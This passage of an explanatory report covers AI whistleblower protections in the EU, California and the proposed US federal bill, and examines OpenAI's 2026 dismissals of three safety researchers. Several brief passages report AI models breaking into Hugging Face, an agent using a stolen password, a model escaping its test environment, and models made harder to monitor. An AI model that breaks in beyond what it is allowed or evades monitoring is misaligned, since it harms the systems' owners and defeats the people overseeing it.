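People outside the EU may still be able to send information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides such a model. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask them questions while they remain anonymous.

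This provides part of what the 2024 letter asked for, an anonymous way to reach a regulator without going through the employer. Whistleblowers need to choose the right form, though, because the European Commission's separate complaints page, the *AI Act Complaints Tool*, requires people to give their names and contact details.

The Commission launched the whistleblower tool in November 2025, more than eight months before the directive began to cover the AI Act. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, the Commission acknowledged the gap and stressed that encryption would protect people's identities. BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations* notes that the directive might already have covered some AI-related reports, such as those about data privacy or product safety. Someone reporting only a breach of the AI Act had to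 rely on anonymity.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter describes signs of a healthy risk culture. Companies should tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and make it easy to find, for example by publishing it. They should not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about severe risks from their models. Those risks could exist even where no rule has been broken, so the code goes further than the directive in that respect.

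But the code presents these points as examples, and an employee probably could not sue a company for ignoring them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Even so, xAI had not published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026.

### Reports and cases so far

By early December 2026, no official figures showed how many AI employees had used these laws, and no retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 had become widely known. The Commission's page for its whistleblower tool does not list the number of reports received. Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees.

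In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The allegation concerns OpenAI's treatment of the public, not retaliation against staff, but the case shows that the office that receives employees' reports is willing to sue a frontier lab. Under the TFAIA, only that office can seek civil penalties, so an employee who reports that a lab has broken its own framework depends on the office to act.

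California's annual figures on employee reports will cover only those the Attorney General has reviewed, so they will omit warnings that stay inside a lab's anonymous channel. SB 53 also does not require the Attorney General to count reports from engineers outside the safety teams, because those engineers are not covered employees.

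## The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law could protect AI workers in every state, including the contractors whom California's SB 53 leaves out. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced such a bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025. It had not become law by early December 2026. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, which helped convince lawmakers that existing law had gaps.

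### Who and what the bill covers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum for a company's revenue or the computing power behind its models, so it would cover a nurse whose hospital uses AI to rank patients as well as a researcher at a frontier lab. It excludes common products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

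A worker could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. For example, if a former contractor could still access the server that holds the weights of a lab's newest model, an engineer could report this even if nobody had copied the weights and the lab had broken no law. But the definition probably would not cover a model that breaks out of its test environment by itself, because no person acquires it.

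A worker could also report an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. Breaches of state law do not count, so someone who reported only that a lab had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections. An AI violation can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. In both cases, the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct qualifies.

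### What "substantial and specific danger" requires

The phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied the phrase for decades without requiring a catastrophe, whereas SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for reports of danger. In federal employees' cases, courts have considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm is.

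A tester who finds that a model due for release next month gives effective help with biological weapons would have a good case, because the tester can name the model, the weakness and the date. A researcher who thinks AI will probably escape human control within ten years would have a weaker case, even though the harm could be far greater. The standard is poorly suited to many worries about frontier AI because they concern dangers that are distant and hard to describe.

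The words "failure to appropriately respond" cause a separate problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique named after the bill, call them unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. This somewhat overstates the burden, since the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief. But the wording could also fail to protect someone who reports early, such as a tester who discovers a danger in the morning and tells a regulator that afternoon, before the company has had time to respond. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, which would solve both problems.

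### Who may receive a report

The bill protects reports to the Attorney General, to regulators and law enforcement agencies, and to any member or committee of Congress. It also protects workers who report internally to a supervisor or to anyone else at the company who they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Unlike New York's law, the bill does not require workers to tell the company first. It also protects people who testify or assist in an official investigation.

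The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect statements to journalists, independent experts or the public. If a researcher told a regulator about a skipped safety test, heard nothing for six months and then went to a newspaper, the bill would not protect the disclosure to the newspaper.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give staff a safer way to report concerns to the government, but it would not require any company to set up a reporting channel. The 2024 letter asked for much more, including an anonymous reporting process and some protection for going public.

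Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure of unclassified information if earlier reports have brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. They concede that protecting employees who go straight to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. That is broadly true of private companies, but the Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who speak to the press, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to take marshals off some flights. The AI bill uses the older law's standard for danger but doesn't give employees the same freedom to choose whom they tell.

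### From dismissal to court

Suppose the engineer who found the insecure server tells a senator's office, and the lab fires the engineer on March 2. Before suing, the engineer would have to file a complaint with the Department of Labor, which would handle it under the rules for aviation whistleblowers.

Those rules allow only 90 days to file, so the engineer would seemingly have until May 31, a deadline that is easy to miss. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives the time limit for filing a claim as at least three years, but the bill's longer limits apply to the later court case. Those limits are six years from the retaliation and three years from when the worker learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues take the deadline to be the later of the first two dates, though the bill does not state this explicitly.

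The department notifies the company and everyone else named in the complaint, then investigates. As under SB 53, once the engineer shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company needs strong evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway. If investigators find reasonable cause to believe the engineer, the aviation rules let the department order the company to take the engineer back while the dispute continues.

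If the engineer files on May 15 and has no final decision by November 11, 180 days later, they can take the case to a federal district court and ask for a jury, unless they caused the delay in bad faith. An engineer who wins gets the job back with the same seniority and receives twice the lost pay with interest, plus compensation that includes legal and expert fees. Someone who earned $25,000 a month and was out of work for 20 months would receive $1 million in back pay, plus interest. The bill includes no fines for the company and, unlike the SEC's programme, no rewards for information.

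Under the bill, workers cannot waive these rights by contract, and a company cannot force them into arbitration before they seek relief. A former OpenAI employee who had signed the old exit release could still have brought a retaliation claim. But the release's ban on public criticism would have remained in force, because the bill does not give anyone a right to criticise a company publicly.

### Three gaps its supporters want closed

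Sayidali, Ganz and Koch want Congress to pass the bill but identify three gaps in it and in the related proposals. They are advocates as well as researchers. Koch runs AIWI, and Sayidali and Ganz are affiliated with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. All three also co-wrote the critique by Gitau and colleagues.

One concern is that the bill helps only people who have already spoken up. A court would refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but a company could still intimidate staff with agreements that appear to forbid such reports. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 already bans agreements that impede reports to that agency, and one case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule would probably help hesitant employees more than larger damages would, because they could rely on it before taking any risk.

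The bill also covers only people whom an employer pays. Academics and volunteers who test models depend on access that the lab can withdraw. Gitau and colleagues add that staff of evaluation organisations often examine a lab's models under a partnership, unpaid by the lab. The bill would stop such an organisation from firing a tester for a protected report, but it would not stop the lab from cutting off the tester's access. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would still leave out researchers who probe public models without an invitation.

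The third gap concerns equity, and Sayidali and colleagues want to add a sentence making it unlawful retaliation to take back a whistleblower's equity. Workers already have a reasonable argument that the existing text covers this, because it bans discrimination "in any other manner", including after employment ends. It is harder to predict how a court would value shares in a private company, or whether it would count unvested shares towards double back pay. The bill also does not mention immigration status, which matters to staff whose visas depend on their employer.

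Sayidali and colleagues call their proposed changes modest, and these three mostly are. The longer critique goes further, proposing fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation ($100 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue) and up to five years in prison for the most serious retaliation. A lawmaker who agrees that whistleblowers need protection could reasonably hesitate over these penalties.

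### A bipartisan bill that has not moved

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in the Senate. BillTrack50 lists a fourth Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, as a sponsor. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version. In June 2025, 22 groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Government Accountability Project, wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate's health, education and labour committee, to support the bill. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, they argued that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

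The bill went to Cassidy's committee the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* records no action since. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both versions only as introduced. The Senate can pass whistleblower legislation quickly when nobody objects. In May 2026, it approved a separate bill to expand protections for government contractors' workers (congress.wiki, 2026).

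There is no prominent public campaign against S. 1792, so the reasons for the delay are partly guesswork. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that more than thirty senators from both parties belong to a whistleblower caucus, but also that any such law must balance disclosure against companies' legitimate interest in their trade secrets. OnLabor thinks the bill strikes this balance better than California's law. A lab might disagree, because the bill lets staff take secrets to any member of Congress, and members have constitutional immunity for what they reveal in debate. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that reports containing trade secrets go only to a designated office, which would address much of that objection.

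Business groups could also complain that they cannot know what an "appropriate" response to a danger is, or that the bill reaches far beyond frontier labs. Senator Chuck Grassley has defended it against the more general charge that it interferes with free markets. In his office's *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, he replied that government is "legitimately a referee within the free enterprise system".

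### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, the leading Democratic sponsor of S. 1792, tried to attach nearly identical protections to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. This version's main advantage over S. 1792 was a better chance of getting a vote. Sayidali and colleagues write that it extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered independent contractors.

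The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists what is evidently this amendment, number 6115, among more than 200 filed that day. It was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators could call it up for consideration but had not yet done so. In mid-July the Congressional Record still described other amendments to the defence bill as only "intended to be proposed". By early December there was no public sign that the Senate had adopted Grassley and Coons's text. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, and negotiators can still add provisions then.

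That same June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included whistleblower protections in a much larger House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The procedure and remedies match those in S. 1792, but the draft defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law and drops the category of security vulnerabilities.

The proposed act may protect some reports of dangers that break no law, because it also covers disclosures described in the Whistleblower Protection Act. Those include disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, whether or not anyone failed to respond to the danger. But an employer could argue that a private employee cannot make a disclosure under a law written for federal staff. Congress could avoid that dispute by writing the danger standard directly into the bill.

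The draft would also create new federal duties for labs, which would give employees more violations to report. For example, a large developer could not legally misrepresent important facts in the report it must file after an outside audit. An employee who knew the report was false could tell the Attorney General without having to show the model was dangerous.

These protections came with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Whistleblower groups had already opposed federal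 pre-emption in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), arguing that it would remove state safety standards. Without those standards, an employee who exposed a skipped test might no longer be reporting a violation of any law. Some of the people most likely to support the whistleblower section therefore had reason to oppose the whole draft.

### What the new Congress changes

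Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of S. 1792 will have to reintroduce it, and Obernolte and Trahan will need the new Congress to take up their draft. A Democrat will chair the Senate committee where S. 1792 stalled. Grassley will be in the minority, but that should matter less because the bill has sponsors from both parties.

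AI legislation in general has better prospects. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI even before the election, though progress might be slow. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A broad bill could include whistleblower protections, or could delay them while Congress argues about the rest of it. President Trump would have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto.

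If the sponsors reintroduce the bill, they could easily remove "failure to appropriately respond" and add a ban on agreements that discourage reports. Even a stronger version would probably not help the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, because the current text has no provision covering retaliation that happened before the bill became law.

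## OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working closely with outside researchers. Little of the evidence is public. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can use a real violation as an excuse to dismiss a critic.

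### The researchers and the sequence of events

Korbak studied whether people can follow a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak was also METR's technical contact when OpenAI let it investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, also worked on that investigation. He was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three describe these roles in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

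The main events, all in 2026, were:

- September 1: The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made the model harder to monitor.
- September 12: Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access.
- Late September: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord that commits labs to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days later, according to Koch and two co-authors.
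- October 1: The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals.
- October 7: An OpenAI research leader sent staff a memo that responded to the researchers' recommendations.
- October 8: The researchers published their letter.
- October 9: OpenAI defended the dismissals in a post on X.
- October 29: Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case.

### The reasons each researcher heard

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody told him which messages were the problem and that OpenAI put nothing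 in writing.

Korbak's defence is that talking to METR was his job. The researchers add in their letter that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he "made every effort" to follow the policies in place at the time. This leaves open the possibility that he made a mistake.

Balesni says OpenAI told him during his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. An agreement between labs is hard to negotiate without talking to people outside the company. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

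Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. The reason she gives doesn't involve outside evaluators, so the three dismissals may not all have had the same cause.

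### OpenAI's explanation

On October 1, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. In an October 9 post, the company called the investigation "thorough" and the policies "clear", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

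OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. If that is right, the reason Korbak heard was incomplete.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the rules involved. Employers often avoid explaining dismissals in public, to protect people's privacy and avoid providing material for a lawsuit. A detailed explanation might also reveal the secrets OpenAI wanted to protect. These reasons don't explain why it gave Korbak nothing in writing. Balesni has invited the company to send any specific concerns directly to the three.

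*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. These could be different secrets, since "infrastructure" usually means the systems that train and run a model rather than its design. The researchers deny that they were the source for The Information's article, and point out that the article undermined their efforts to get labs to limit designs that are hard to monitor.

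The expert was apparently Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete messages automatically. Redwood had investigated the Hugging Face break-in with METR, so Korbak and Balesni had an obvious professional reason to talk to its staff.

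The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Someone leaking model designs would want to delete the messages, but people who work on security often use the same setting to limit what a phone thief could read. The deletion may also have destroyed the best record of what the researchers said, including anything that would clear them.

### The two accounts compared

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Public evidence |
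|---|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak misuse his contact with METR? | It was his job, and he tried to follow the rules | He violated information policies; no details given | His messages are not public, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals |
| Did Balesni share secrets? | No, and he checked with his managers | He violated information policies; no details given | The documents he shared and any approvals are not public |
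| Did Wang misuse an executive's inbox? | She opened one email by accident and reported it | She violated information policies; no details given | Her requests to IT and her report to the executive are not public |
| Did they leak to The Information? | No | No public accusation found | The source is unknown |
| Were the rules clear? | OpenAI was still writing some of them | Yes | The rules for the METR investigation are not public |
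| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Outspokenness on safety or work with outsiders | Repeated misconduct and loss of trust | No document showing the motive is public |

Documents could settle several of these questions. The IT department may have a record of Wang's requests, and the executive should have her message about the email. Balesni's managers would know whether he checked in with them. METR should have any messages Korbak sent it, unless they were set to disappear, so OpenAI is not the only possible source.

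In their letter, the researchers also mention rumours about a memo shared at board level. They say OpenAI never raised this with them and that the allegation rests on a mistaken assumption. Under OpenAI's published policy, misconduct investigators interview the people involved. The memo may only have been office gossip, but if it was a reason for the dismissals and OpenAI never asked the researchers about it, the investigation was less thorough than the company says.

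### The letter of October 8

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI, and made three recommendations. First, OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR. Second, OpenAI and other labs should not pursue developments that make their models even harder to monitor. Third, OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

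In the October 7 memo, which OpenAI shared with NPR, the research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI publicly repeated that it was committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

OpenAI's agreement with the third recommendation is in tension with its claim that it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies. The researchers wanted clearer rules so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI could reply that its general rules on secrets were already clear and only the guidance on working with outsiders needed improvement. That would be reasonable if someone had sent model designs to a friend, but less so if Korbak had answered one of METR's questions in too much detail.

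The second recommendation is harder to accept when it means giving up a useful model. Koch and two co-authors point out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which by OpenAI's own account is harder to monitor. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the dismissed researchers as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

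### Questions from Congress

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led the October 29 letter to Altman. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions in all, according to Constantin, and wanted answers by November 13.

OpenAI was not legally obliged to reply to the letter, but Casar's party will soon control the House, whose committees can issue subpoenas. By early December, there was no widely known reply from OpenAI, lawsuit by the researchers, board review of the dismissals, or new rule on contact with outside groups.

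### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in similar circumstances in April 2024. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported the dismissals. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which was developing ways to control AI smarter than humans. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK's *OpenAI fires researchers* noted that the dismissals followed an internal investigation but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

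Zvi relays Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*. Aschenbrenner had shared a document with people outside the company after removing confidential information. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028, which he said was already the team's public mission. It also called him "unforthcoming" because he could not remember who had received the document, though the company could easily look this up because it was a Google document.

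Aschenbrenner also said he had given board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said managers later told him that they had dismissed him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

Zvi concluded that the leak was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's statements were "true and complete", but Zvi had heard only one side. According to Aschenbrenner, a team had gone through all his communications and this document was the worst thing it found. Such a search could supply a pretext, because a company that reads everything an employee has written will often find some breach of its rules, whatever its reason for looking.

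### A safety executive in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

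If a colleague did complain about her, OpenAI had to take the complaint seriously, whatever she thought of the product. Managers who wanted her gone might also have treated a weak complaint as a strong one. Outsiders would need the personnel file to judge, which OpenAI has good reason to keep private. Clearer confidentiality rules would not have prevented this dispute, because OpenAI didn't accuse her of leaking anything.

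Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". The earlier cases are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove a pattern. People who object to a launch and keep their jobs rarely make the news, so it is hard to know how OpenAI usually treats its critics.

### Why motive is hard to prove

Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for giving a warning. So a court has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how soon the dismissal followed the warning and whether the employer punished other people for the same conduct. Comparing punishments is much harder when the rules are vague or managers enforce them only occasionally.

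Suppose 20 researchers at a lab regularly message outside evaluators. The lab's policy, read strictly, forbids many of these messages, but managers have never objected. After a leak, the lab checks the phones of three researchers, finds forbidden messages on each and dismisses all three, who are also its most outspoken critics. The lab's stated reason, that they broke the policy, is true, but it never checked the other 17 researchers' phones, which may contain similar messages.

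The lab might have had an innocent reason for choosing those three. Perhaps they had the most contact with outsiders, so they were the obvious people to check after a leak. But the researchers who talk most to outside safety groups may also criticise the company most, which makes it hard to tell whether the lab chose them for their contacts or their criticism. Most of the evidence that could help answer this is in the lab's own files, and an employee would normally have to start a legal case to see it.

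Casar and his colleagues asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Knowing how many employees had shared similar information and kept their jobs would be at least as useful. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if it had consistently dismissed people for the same conduct, whatever their views on safety.

In its October 9 statement, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". This emphasis on trust makes the motive even harder to identify, because a manager can lose trust in someone for leaking a secret or for embarrassing the manager in front of the board.

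### Confidentiality and work with evaluators

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its information. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest has no bearing on whether the three researchers did anything wrong, but it may explain why the company was wary. Strict confidentiality rules also benefit evaluators, because a lab will show them more if it expects its secrets to stay safe.

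But an evaluator cannot investigate a security breach without confidential information, and the employee who answers its questions has to decide quickly what to share. Suppose an evaluator asks which stolen password an AI agent used. The answer would help the evaluator reconstruct the attack, but it could also help a hacker if the message leaked before the owner changed the password. The employee could ask a lawyer and wait several days, but METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI, according to Nolan. Someone reading the message a month later might see a breach of policy without knowing how little time the employee had to decide.

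Koch and two co-authors accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. The criticism is fair if OpenAI dismissed Korbak for ordinary conversations with METR. But the promise did not let each employee choose what to share, and OpenAI says the misconduct went further than that.

A lab could avoid many of these disputes by listing what its contact person may share and naming someone who will answer questions about unclear cases the same day. It could also require the contact to use a company account that keeps a copy of every message. If the lab later accused the contact of leaking, the record might clear them or show that they had ignored an instruction. This system would suit a formal investigation better than Balesni's negotiations with several labs, where people may need to speak informally before their companies agree on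 anything.

### What the 2024 letter and the law would protect

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock had no firm opinion on whether the dismissals were justified, because the facts were unclear.

The third principle of the 2024 letter does cover such disclosures, as long as staff protect trade secrets. If one of the researchers had told Greenblatt that OpenAI's models were becoming harder to monitor, the principle would probably have covered this, but it probably would not have covered an explanation of the design responsible. The fourth principle, on disclosing confidential information, would not matter if the three disclosed none, as they say. Neither the letter nor the law would protect Wang if all Wang did was open the wrong email.

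The researchers might have a stronger legal claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. They probably count as covered employees under SB 53, because they worked on assessing or managing severe risks. If Balesni had reasonable cause to believe that a new model posed a catastrophic danger, and reporting it to an executive with authority over him contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to meet the law's high standard of proof to defend the dismissal. But the researchers' letter doesn't identify any such report.

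SB 53 would also have protected a suitable report to California's Attorney General, who issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity risks in the same week as the dismissals. But Korbak and Balesni had little reason to make such a report, because they thought they were helping evaluators as part of their jobs. Whistleblower laws are designed for people who report danger or wrongdoing, and are poorly suited to cases where an employer punishes someone for routine cooperation with outsiders.

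Aschenbrenner's memo to the board was closer to a conventional warning. In 2024, California's general whistleblower statute would have protected him for sending it only if he reasonably believed that OpenAI's weak security broke the law. SB 53 would now also protect such a warning if it concerned a catastrophic danger and went to a recipient the law covers. SB 53 would not protect him for sending a document to outside researchers.

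The executive who opposed erotica on ChatGPT would have had less protection. Her objection could count as risk-related criticism under the 2024 letter's broad wording, so a company that accepted the letter's principles should not have punished her for it. But SB 53 would not apply to an ordinary disagreement over a product launch. The general statute would help only if she had reported a suspected violation of law, such as the product illegally exposing children to sexual material. If she really had discriminated against a colleague, OpenAI could have dismissed her for that under any of these rules.

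## Public petitions and resignations in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short petition by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI endorsed the petition, and the three researchers it later dismissed in September had all signed it. Other staff went public that year by resigning or by talking anonymously to a reporter.

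### What the petition asked for

The signatories warned that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They thought that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. One such tool might let inspectors check that a company in another country had stopped training a model.

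The AI workers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The petition had 1,134 signatories on its first day and 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) noted the total. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the first-day signatories, 867 (76%) gave their names.

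A slightly later count, which Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and put the share who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These shares are rough, partly because some Google signatories work outside DeepMind. Zvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

### Support from the companies

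Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the petition. The signatories also included Saunders, Ziegler and Nanda, who had signed the 2024 letter, and Joshua Achiam, who had called that letter a serious error. Executives had much less reason to object to the petition than to the letter, because it asked a government to act rather than asking companies to give up power over their staff.

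Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

An employee is fairly safe signing a petition that the chief scientist has also signed, so the petition is a poor test of whether a lab tolerates criticism its leaders haven't approved. Still, 267 people withheld their names on the first day. Some may have feared their employer, while others may only have wanted to avoid online abuse.

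No signatory has publicly reported retaliation for signing, and the three dismissed researchers did not cite the petition as a reason for their dismissal. Jasmine Wang had a particular connection to the petition because, according to the researchers' letter, as reported by NPR, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. But OpenAI would have had little reason to punish her for signing a statement it publicly supported.

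### Why the petition contained so little evidence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the petition was "softpedaling". He thought its opening description of a better future as "not guaranteed" was absurdly mild for a technology that might destroy civilisation. Tim Fist, another commentator, pointed out that the petition did not specify what governments should do or give conclusive evidence that would persuade lawmakers.

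Zvi agreed that the wording was vague but thought it had to be, since blunter language would have attracted fewer signatures. Confidentiality also means that a petition across several companies can reveal what many insiders believe, but very little of the evidence that convinced them. A Meta engineer cannot vouch for an OpenAI test result without seeing it, and the OpenAI employees who have seen it usually cannot show it to Meta.

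### The February resignations

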